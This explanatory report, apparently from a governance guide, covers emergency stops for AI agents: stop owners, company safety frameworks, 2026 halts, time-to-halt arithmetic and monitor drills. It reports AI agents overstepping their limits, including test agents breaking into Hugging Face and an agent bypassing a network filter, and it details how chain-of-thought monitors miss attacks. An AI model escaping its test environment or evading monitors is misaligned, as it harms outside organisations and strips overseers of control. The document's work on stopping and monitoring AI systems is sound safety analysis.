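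When a call only alerts somebody else, however, the caller needs a reply. In 2013 smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station and passengers pulled the alarm. Nobody told them it had been received, the doors stayed shut, and about thirteen people climbed out onto the track. A warehouse clerk who recommends a stop and hears nothing may also try to stop the system himself, perhaps by disconnecting the returns database. The duty manager should tell callers what she has decided.

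AI agents add the danger of impersonation. Perez describes an agent that took orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. He concludes that an agent should not judge whether a stop command is genuine. A separate system should check who sent the command and whether that person may give it. The control should only be able to stop the agent, so that an impostor who gained access to it could interrupt the service but not take it over.

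Identity checks slow down an emergency stop, and a duty manager who has forgotten her password can't stop the agent even if she has the authority to. The retailer can reduce this risk by having her log in at the start of each shift and use the stop control on a test copy of the agent.

A stop can also be too broad, even when it is honest and properly authorised. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A company can limit such losses by setting an early date to check whether each stop can be narrowed.

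### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. The May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his categories and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. He then excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

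In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Among the other 241 incidents, companies withdrew the system themselves in 76, agencies or governments ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. An automatic technical cutoff, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped the system in only 32.

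The study also found that a stop was possible, at least in principle, in all 972 incidents without one. In 340, someone had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing. The missing element was legal or institutional in 506 cases and technical in 126.

"Legal" here covers cases in which the technical means to stop a system existed but no law or institution permitted or compelled anyone to use it. For example, courts kept using COMPAS, software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, despite evidence of inaccuracy and racial bias, and no institution had the job of suspending it. Appointing a duty manager at the software company would not have filled that gap, so the 506 cases should not be read as a count of companies that failed to name a stop owner.

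The 340 unused stops are closer to the problem that naming an owner addresses, since somebody could have acted. But the study does not show how many of those organisations had named one. The category is also uncertain, because a stop might count as either available or missing if a company could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so. The two models' classifications differed on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents.

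For agents the pattern reverses. Of the 35 gaps that involved agentic systems, 30 were technical.

| | Legal or institutional gap | Technical gap |
|---|---|---|
| **By type of harm** | | |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| **By degree of autonomy** | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

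The agentic group consists mostly of vehicles and robots, so the reversal may be weaker evidence than it seems for building better controls over naming more owners. Fifteen of the 30 technical gaps involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents like the retailer's. Cutting off a payment credential is usually a much easier engineering problem than stopping a car safely within a second.

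The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on 91% of decisions about which incidents to keep, 80% of those about what stopped the system, and 60% of those about whether a stop was possible. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This measure tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they did here. Perez settled some disagreements himself and the rest by rules he had fixed in advance, most of which worked against his argument. He re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. He has no agreement rate for the split between legal and technical gaps.

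That split depends heavily on a rule about deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms. The study classed every such gap as legal, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the material. When Perez counted the 78 disputed cases settled by this rule as technical instead, the legal share fell from 80% to 68%. But both models also cited the rule in their reasoning for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If all of those counted as technical, the legal share would be about 41%. This is an extreme case, because the models might have called some of them legal without the rule. Even so, the legal majority is much less certain than the finding that most of the recorded incidents had no stop.

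Even the 80% figure describes only the database, not AI systems in general. The database records things that went wrong, so a company that quietly stops its agent before anyone is harmed is unlikely to appear in it.

### Finding the owner of a running agent

There is little good evidence on how many companies have named a stop owner. Duffus and May's claim that few banks could identify one is their own judgement, since the Wolters Kluwer survey had no question about this. They also say that many banks cannot produce an up-to-date list of where they use AI, ranked by risk. If so, those banks would need to find out which AI systems they have before they could assign an owner to each one.

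They recommend that banks list every use of AI and give each high-risk one a named owner. For agents, the list would be most useful if it also recorded the owner's deputy, the accounts the agent can reach and where staff can find the stop control. An engineer who sees strange payments at night could then look up the agent by its credential and call the right person.

The register will go out of date as people change jobs. An agent whose owner left in March may keep running until it causes trouble in June, when nobody knows who owns it. The retailer could prevent this by issuing payment credentials only to agents with a current owner, and by letting each credential expire unless the owner renews it every few months. A forgotten agent would then lose its access. This could interrupt a useful service, so the system should warn the owner's manager well before the credential expires.

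Customers cannot yet rely on public registers to find out who can stop an AI system. Perez describes an EU database of high-risk systems and a Vietnamese portal that publishes information about AI systems, but he mentions no requirement in either to name a person who can stop one. A review of 30 deployed agents that he cites found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related items, and almost nothing about oversight or stop features. Some of those developers may have good arrangements that they keep private, but a customer cannot tell. The retailer should ask its provider directly for a number to call, then test it in the middle of the night to find out who answers.

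## Who can stop a model at the AI companies

If the retailer's refund agent runs on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, a retailer calling that company would need to know who there has the authority to switch off the model itself. Each company has a safety framework, a policy for handling models that could do catastrophic harm. These frameworks are the obvious place to look for who has that authority, although a run of wrong refunds is far less serious than the harms they cover.

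As of early December 2026, the current safety frameworks appear to be version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. OpenAI was preparing a replacement for its framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

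### Who decides under the frameworks

Anthropic's policy is the most specific about who decides. Its experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the final decision on the report and on any training or release plans that depend on it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Otherwise they have no vote on it, though the trust can request an outside review.

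At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before its public release.

Google DeepMind doesn't identify its decision-maker. If a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds, "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before the model goes to outside users. Some thresholds also require this finding for high-risk use inside Google, but none requires it for further training. The framework's three-sentence section on governance mentions escalation procedures, but not who makes the final decision.

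Most of these decisions are about whether to start something, and the companies can schedule them. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a partial exception because they cover all publicly available models and give the company's reasons for continuing to offer them. But Anthropic publishes them only every three to six months, and a duty manager with a faulty agent has only minutes to act.

### The provisions closest to a halt

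Anthropic's closest provision is in an appendix about competitors. If the company has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its rivals, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other situations it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Pausing deployment could include withdrawing a running model from its users, but Anthropic commits only to considering a pause, and the passage specifies no trigger, time limit or person responsible. Anthropic added this wording in April. In its notes on the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had always been free to pause development when it saw fit and wanted to make this clearer.

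OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* committed the company to pause a model's development if the model reached the "Critical" risk level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That commitment covers training, so a product already in use could keep running. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU legal requirements, is more relevant to deployed models. It lists "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" among the severe risks. OpenAI also maintains response teams that "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". Containing an incident could include switching off a model, but the passage does not specify whether the teams need the leadership's approval to do so or how quickly they must act. OpenAI's more detailed incident response plan may answer both questions.

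Google DeepMind's closest provision to a halt is a revision of the model's safety case, the written argument that the model is safe enough to use. If staff learn after a release that a model is more dangerous than they thought, they revise the safety case and submit any major revision to the same unnamed governance function. The review "might result in updates to the related residual risk assessment or safety case". The company may also strengthen its safeguards, such as by monitoring users more closely. If a model poses a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with governments. Google could presumably still withdraw the model, but these provisions do not require anyone to do so.

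Anthropic's policy allows for halting a running model, and OpenAI's incident teams may be able to do it. But none of the provisions in the companies' frameworks gives a particular person, or whoever is on duty in a particular role, the power to halt a model at once.

OpenAI's firmest stop rule, in its blog post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), requires its safety, security and research teams to pause suspicious activity in training and testing unless they can clear it within 30 minutes. This is close to stop authority, but the alarm goes to three teams, so each may wait for another to act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which may eventually take the decision away from humans. According to the same article, Anthropic is working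 more on detecting sabotage than on automatic shutdown.

### What the companies halted in 2026

In practice, both OpenAI and Anthropic halted work in 2026.

| What the company halted | Who announced it | Individual decision-maker | Time from discovery to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | OpenAI, on 18 August | None named | "Immediately", by OpenAI's account |
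| OpenAI, summer: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | OpenAI, on 18 August | None named | Unknown, as OpenAI gave no start date |
| OpenAI, September: training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | OpenAI, by 25 September | None known | Five days at most |
| Anthropic, from 23 July: external cyber evaluations | Anthropic, in August | None known | Unknown |

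OpenAI's July halt most resembles an emergency stop. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the company quickly paused a whole class of research runs without first working out which were dangerous. It soon restored a more limited way for models to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case to decide what could resume. Halting these runs was easier than stopping a product because no customer was waiting for the results.

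The two-week pause is harder to assess. It applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind, which had not yet begun. Fortune described the pause as OpenAI's first in any part of development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. It had also concluded on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability. TechSpot noted that OpenAI never said when the slowdown began, so there is no way to measure how quickly it responded.

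It is also unclear who gave the order. The August post lists its author only as "OpenAI". TechSpot attributed parts of it to chief executive Sam Altman, while eWeek quoted chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and research vice president Amelia Glaese, who spoke to reporters about the changes. Any of them might have made the decision, alone or together.

The September pause went further because it included inference, the running of a trained model. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για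 την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, describes the chatbot query as one of several incidents behind the pause.

The pause in inference with tools probably did not cut off customers' agents, though taken literally it could have. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had paused the training and testing of its most capable models, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

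The time to halt a model can be much longer when counted from the first harmful action than from its discovery. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes Anthropic's halt, which illustrates the difference. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of which dated back to April. Even if Anthropic acted within hours of finding out, the halt could have come about three months after the first harmful action.

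Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new models, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident.

These halts mostly affected research, training and testing, where the company bears nearly all the consequences. They are weak evidence of how a company would behave if it had to withdraw a popular product from paying customers. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from the public in June because of a government order.

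### Why holding back a release is not an emergency stop

In its November post, OpenAI gave another example of caution, its decision to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until it had more time to meet its safety standards. The decision may have been sensible and expensive, but it was not an emergency stop, because the public was not using the model. There was no service to end and no customer who needed a backup, and managers could take weeks to decide without anyone outside the company being harmed.

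The bigger difference is what happens when management is slow or divided. Without a decision, an unreleased model stays unreleased, which is the cautious outcome, while a model in use keeps running and can go on causing harm. A company can have an excellent process for approving releases and still have nobody on call at night who can stop a model.

Holding back a release may also leave the model running inside the company. OpenAI treats use by its own employees as a separate stage with its own safety review. Deciding not to release a model would not stop it from deleting employees' files, for example.

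### The White House Accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

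None of these measures by itself gives anyone new power to halt a system. An auditor reports on whether a company's controls work, usually long after the event. A board committee might press management to withdraw a model, but boards can already give executives orders, and the committee is unlikely to be available when an agent starts misbehaving. Internal controls are the most promising of the three because a company could choose to include a stop owner among them. The auditor could then check who was on duty on a given night and whether that person's stop control worked in the last drill.

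In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the AI companies embed outside evaluators and coordinate checkpoints for their models' capabilities. According to Perez, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and Altman committed OpenAI to accepting evaluators. Perez objects that these proposals address the pace of development but not how anyone would stop a system already in operation.

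Evaluators could still make a stop more likely, because they might notice a dangerous pattern that employees had become used to. Like the retailer's warehouse clerk, they could only recommend a stop, so they would need access to the evidence and a direct way to reach someone with the authority to act. Perez wants the law to guarantee independent evaluators access to the evidence, so that it does not depend on the company's goodwill.

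### Should the decision stay inside the company?

The best reason to keep the decision to stop a model inside the company is speed. The company's own staff can see the logs, know the system and control the servers. Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days, which is reasonable for a long technical document but too slow for an emergency. Google DeepMind also cautions that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing and that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, so an outsider with less information might well judge worse.

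Companies also worry that governments will intervene clumsily. When the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5, Anthropic argued that the weakness that prompted the order was narrow and already known. Perez reports that the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

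The companies' other argument is about competition. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It dropped an earlier commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its rivals did, and gives this as the reason. OpenAI likewise cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common standards, according to Anews. The argument is serious for long pauses in development. It is much weaker for an emergency stop, because a company that switches off a faulty model overnight loses some revenue and goodwill but hardly falls behind in research.

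Critics object that the people who decide whether to stop a model also gain if it keeps running. At Anthropic, the chief executive helps decide whether a risk is acceptable and is also responsible for the company's commercial success. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter Frontier Risk, calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

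A company can also rewrite its own rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy, such as the one that let the trust request outside reviews, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose every change and the board approves it. Outside pressure may matter more than the frameworks. Senator Bernie Sanders threatened the companies with Senate action about a week before OpenAI announced its slowdown. TechSpot wondered how much the threat had influenced the decision, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

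Perez would also legally require companies to maintain the means of stopping an agent at every point where someone could halt it, and would let a public authority order an emergency halt at the level of the infrastructure that agents run on. The companies accept part of the case for outside control. Anthropic's policy favours having third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman want society to decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but leave open who would enforce the limit. In July, 1,293 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, called for an international capacity to pace the automation of AI research.

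The critics are right about the conflict of interest, but an outsider would usually be too slow, as the companies argue. The power to halt a model could therefore belong to someone inside the company who has no part in approving releases. For example, an engineer on the safety team's night rota could halt a model at once, without asking the chief executive. A public authority could hold a second, slower power to halt a model that the company has decided to keep running.

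## What triggers a stop and how quickly it must happen

A company that promises to switch off its AI system in one minute is usually counting only the time the control takes to work after somebody decides to use it. The harm may have been growing for hours by then, because even an on-call engineer with the authority to halt the system must first learn that something is wrong.

### The parts of the time to halt

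The time to halt a system has five parts. Detection runs from the first harmful action until a monitor or a person notices it. Notification then runs until the alert reaches the stop owner, and decision runs until the owner chooses to stop the system. Execution is the time the stop control takes to work. Settling is the time needed to deal with work in progress, such as refunds the agent requested just before it lost access, and ends when none of that work can do further harm.

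Suppose a fault on a busy sale day makes the retailer's agent overpay its European customers by €2,000 a minute. With invented figures, the stop might go like this:

| Part | What happens | Minutes | Overpaid meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitor on the payment ledger notices too many refunds | 3 | €6,000 |
| Notification | The duty manager's phone rings and she answers | 1 | €2,000 |
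| Decision | She looks at the ledger and decides to stop refunds | 3 | €6,000 |
| Execution | Her control disables the agent's credential | 1 | €2,000 |
| Settling | The payment service pays or cancels the refunds already in its queue | 2 | €4,000 |
| Total | | 10 | €20,000 |

The retailer could truthfully advertise a one-minute stop, although the fault leads to ten minutes of overpayments. Making the control work instantly would save the retailer €2,000, while detecting the fault after one minute instead of three could save €4,000.

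### How much time the stop owner has

A company can work out how fast a stop must be from the harm it can bear. If harm accrues at a steady rate r and the system takes time T to halt, the total harm is r × T. To keep that harm within a limit H, T must not exceed H/r. If the retailer's limit is €20,000 and harm accrues at €2,000 a minute, it has ten minutes to halt the system, and the stop in the table takes the full ten minutes.

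Managers have to choose H before an incident, because someone who is already losing money will be tempted to raise it. They also have to estimate r for a bad fault. The retailer could start from the largest refund the agent is allowed to pay and how many refunds it can pay each minute.

A delay in one part of the stop leaves less time for the others. If the duty manager took 30 minutes to decide instead of three, the whole stop would take 37 minutes and cost €74,000. The retailer's own designation would also break the limit on a day like this, because it gives the duty manager five minutes to answer before the on-call engineer takes over. Those five minutes would raise the loss to €30,000. The retailer could avoid this by calling both at once.

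The same arithmetic helps set the trigger. Suppose the monitor raises an alert when refunds exceed their usual level by €6,000. A fault of €2,000 a minute would set off the alert after three minutes, and the other seven minutes of the stop would cost a further €14,000. A slower fault of €100 a minute would go unnoticed for an hour, but the retailer would lose only €6,700 in total. A fault of €4,000 a minute would set off the alert after 90 seconds and still cost €34,000, because the rest of the stop takes seven minutes at any rate of loss.

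Sometimes someone outside the company sets the deadline for a stop. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. The 90 minutes started with the order, so they don't include the time the government took to detect the problem and decide to act.

The formula assumes harm accrues at a constant rate, which it may not. If the refund fault began by losing €2,000 a minute and that rate doubled every five minutes, perhaps because customers were telling their friends, the loss would reach €20,000 after a little over six minutes and about €43,000 after ten.

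Irreversible harm is harder to handle. An agent that deletes the only copy of a customer database does all the damage in one action. If the company cannot bear that loss at all, H and the time allowed are both zero, so no stop is fast enough. The company has to prevent the action instead, for example by requiring an employee to approve each deletion, or by delaying each deletion for an hour so that the stop owner has time to cancel it.

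### Acting on an uncertain alert

An alert may be false, and the duty manager can either check it while the agent runs or stop the agent and check afterwards. Besides r, her choice depends on the chance p that the alert is real, the time d that checking takes, and the loss c from a needless stop.

If she lets the agent run while she checks the alert, a real fault will do r × d of harm. The fault is real with probability p, so the expected harm is p × r × d. She should stop the agent before checking when this exceeds c.

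Suppose checking an alert takes 30 minutes, during which a real fault would cost €60,000. A needless stop would cost €3,000 in overtime and delayed refunds. She should therefore stop the system before checking whenever the chance of a real fault is above 5%. At 5%, one alert in twenty is real, and stopping for all twenty would cost €60,000, the same as letting the one real fault run during the check.

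If she could verify the alert faster, in three minutes, only €6,000 would be at stake, and it would then make sense to check first unless the alert was more likely than not to be real.

The limit H still applies when the chance of a fault is small. With a 2% chance and a 30-minute check, the rule favours checking first, but if the fault were real, the retailer would lose €74,000. If the retailer cannot bear a loss of more than €20,000, it should give her three minutes to clear the alert and require her to stop the agent if she can't.

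The rule assumes that harm is steady, that the check gives the right answer, and that there is a fair estimate of p, which usually requires a record of how many past alerts were real. It also counts c against every stop, including justified ones that would have happened anyway. Counting c only against false alarms replaces it with (1 − p) × c and lowers the threshold from 5% to about 4.8%, which hardly matters given how rough the other numbers are.

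For a single irreversible action, the stop owner should estimate the chance q that a faulty system would take the action during the check, and the cost L if it did. She should stop the system before checking if p × q × L exceeds c, where p is the chance that the system is faulty and c is the cost of a needless stop. If a faulty agent would have a one in ten chance of wiping a database worth €1 million during the check, and a needless stop costs €3,000, she should stop first when the chance of a fault is above 3%. Where a fault could kill someone, she should stop at once on any serious suspicion, unless stopping would also put people in danger.

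### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI expects staff to pause suspicious activity unless they can clear it within 30 minutes, but this time limit applies only to the decision. Its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (26 August 2026) describes monitors that check a model's tool use and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Staff may end the experiment immediately, and to avoid a pause they must show conclusively that the alert is false. OpenAI wrote that staff are "expected to pause", which SecurityWeek reported more strictly as "required to pause".

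OpenAI also has a separate target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, according to TechSpot. If the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, an hour would pass before anyone paused anything. Neither figure includes the time before detection or the time the pause takes to work. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) points out that OpenAI has not given a total time from the first alert to a stopped agent.

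The best feature of the rule is that an engineer who can't work out what an alert means has to pause the run, a requirement Knight Capital didn't have.

A thirty-minute wait is harder to defend. Pausing a safety test usually wastes some computing time and delays the company's work, while an agent that has escaped a test can harm outsiders. Since c is small and r is large in this case, it would be better to pause first and then check, at least for the most severe alerts. Waiting is easier to justify in a long training run that many people depend on, where frequent false alarms could waste a lot of work.

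OpenAI also plans to clarify who may pause or terminate activity, which could settle which of the teams it alerts has to act.

### The Hugging Face incident as a timeline

OpenAI wrote its report after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The table shows when each company noticed a problem, who worked out the cause and when somebody stopped it. It draws on OpenAI's report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's later account.

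| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | Staff trace an alert to agents in a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI | After another alert, staff take a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Agents break in; staff cut their network access, and the last action comes at 14:14 on 13 July |
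| 16 July | Hugging Face | The company announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI | Staff begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Staff connect their agents to the break-in, tell Hugging Face and block the test from running again |
| 25 July | OpenAI | The company stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
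| 29 July | OpenAI | Staff shut down one more version from the same family of models |

Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems. About 58 hours passed between the first confirmed leak of its internal data and the agents' last action. The break-in happened over a weekend, and noze reports that several security tools produced signals, but nobody gave those signals high enough priority to reveal the full extent of the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

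Identifying the culprit took another week. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Neither company needed to know the culprit to act. Hugging Face cut off an unknown intruder, and OpenAI began stopping its test a day before it connected its models to the break-in.

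OpenAI was slow to decide to stop the test. Its first attempt came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. About two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to other systems, in OpenAI's cloud. A pause half an hour after the alert could have prevented this, if it had worked.

The alert of 27 June is the most troubling because staff correctly traced it to the test, two weeks before the break-in, and still let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule would have required them to ask whether the alert was false, and it wasn't. Paging the right people would therefore probably have led to a pause, provided the company had ranked the alert among the most severe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several such signs. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted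 a faster response, but says this is clearer in hindsight.

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have been ample time to stop the test. But the claim is retrospective and self-reported, and OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying the incident, which makes the same attack easier to catch. OpenAI also doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same weeks, or what the people it paged would have decided.

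### Human decisions and automatic stops

Some faults cause damage faster than a person can respond. If the refund agent could lose €20,000 a minute, the retailer would have one minute in total to stop it, and the duty manager might need that long just to get to her phone. Knight Capital lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute while its router ran. Faults like these require an automatic stop, in which software applies the control as soon as the monitor finds a breach.

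In the €2,000-a-minute example, an automatic stop would remove the notification and decision steps, cutting the delay to six minutes and the loss to €12,000. But an automatic stop can respond only to what the monitor measures. If the retailer had recalled a faulty kettle that morning, refunds would rise for a good reason, and the stop would delay refunds the retailer owed. A duty manager who had heard about the recall would leave the agent running.

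The retailer can combine the two by letting software put refunds on hold while the duty manager decides. If a brief hold costs €300, holding refunds during a three-minute check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 5%, compared with the 50% needed for a full stop. The retailer would have to amend the designation to let the duty manager release a hold after a false alarm, since only the head of payment risk may now order a restart.

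OpenAI is working on a related safeguard that would end a test if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. In a 2 September letter to members of Congress, quoted by Goryachev, OpenAI said it eventually aims for autonomous shutdown for severe issues. This is easier to justify for tests than for products, because shutting down a test by mistake does not cut off any customer's service.

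OpenAI automatically stops some of its customers' agents. According to its developer documentation, the system can block a conversation only if the customer's software sends requests in a form that lets the system recognise them as part of the same conversation. Other requests may produce an alert without a stop, and those sent through the Chat Completions interface get neither from this system. Setting up alerts does not turn on automatic stopping, though a retailer could easily assume it does.

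The wording of an alert can also mislead. Each one includes a field called "request_paused", but OpenAI explains that this shows only whether the system registered a block. It does not confirm that the response stopped. According to OpenAI's help pages, only an account owner, not an administrator, can set up alerts for company accounts on ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The retailer should make sure the alerts reach the duty manager's phone.

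An automatic stop also depends on detection, which is still unreliable. Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time, Axios reports. The attacks were specially designed, so the figures may not apply to ordinary faults. OpenAI cannot yet measure with confidence how often the monitor for its coding agents misses real cases, according to IT Brief UK.

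If the monitor misses a fault, the ten-minute stop never begins. The retailer therefore needs a limit that works without anyone recognising bad behaviour, such as an hourly cap on total refunds at the payment service. Any refund above the cap would wait for an employee. The cap would have to be high enough for busy days, so some loss could still occur, but it would limit the loss each hour even if every alarm failed.

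### False alarms and alert fatigue

A more sensitive monitor catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. Suppose the agent pays 5,000 refunds a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 500, so the duty manager gets ten false alarms a day. If a real fault occurred once a month, only about one alert in 300 (0.3%) would be real, far below the 5% threshold. Stopping the agent at every alert would cost €30,000 a day.

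Checking every alert would be cheaper, but the operator would soon expect each one to be false. People who receive many false alarms tend to answer late or dismiss them without looking, which is called alert fatigue. The formula for uncertain alerts doesn't account for this. A company may be able to afford 19 needless stops for each real fault, but the operator who has to make them may start ignoring alerts.

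AI agents may make the problem worse because they act so often. Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions, including 7,677 on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute. Most of the actions failed, according to Forlini. A person alerted to each one could not have judged them all, and the many failures would have hidden the few that mattered.

The retailer should therefore page the duty manager about totals and patterns. An odd-looking €80 refund can wait for a daily report, but €6,000 of unexplained refunds within a few minutes should wake her. Several alerts with one cause should reach her as one call. Engineers can also filter alerts with a second AI model, as OpenAI does with an automated investigator. That model may filter out an alert about a real fault, so somebody should regularly review a sample of the alerts it rejects.

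Better monitoring also costs money. OpenAI said its system uses computing power equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A retailer whose agent makes small, reversible payments could reasonably spend less on monitoring and rely more on a cap.

### Rehearsing and measuring a stop

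The minutes in the refund example are guesses until somebody measures them. Goryachev recommends running a real test to measure the time from an alert to a stopped agent, and knowing when the company last ran one. A drill should time all five parts, because that measurement leaves out detection and settling, which take half of the ten minutes in the retailer's plan.

The retailer could run the drill on a copy of the agent connected to a test account at the payment service. An engineer would introduce a fault that makes the copy overpay, without telling the duty manager in advance. The alert should reach her in the usual way, and she should use the same kind of control she would use in an emergency. The retailer should tell a few other people beforehand, so that somebody can call off the drill if a real incident begins.

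The time of an alert affects how quickly staff can respond. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, the last just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is based. A drill at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the engineers at their desks, would show little about how they would handle an alert at such an hour.

For each drill, an observer should record:

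- the times of the first wrong refund, the alert, the duty manager's answer, her decision, the moment the control took effect and the last payment to leave the account
- the amount overpaid by then
- who made the decision, and what evidence they had
- whether the deputy took over when the duty manager did not answer
- whether the customer service team picked up the open complaints
- anything that failed, and who will repair it by what date

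By timing each stage of a stop separately, the retailer can see which one to speed up. Suppose a drill takes 16 minutes because detection takes nine minutes instead of three. At €2,000 a minute, the loss would be €32,000, and the likely remedy would be a monitor that reads the ledger more often. If the retailer had recorded only the total time, it might have bought a faster switch instead.

Some drills should use a false alarm to measure how long the duty manager takes to recognise it and to check whether she follows the rule when she can't. The retailer can use the recognition times as d in its calculations. It should judge itself by its slowest drill, because the average can be within ten minutes even when some stops take 20.

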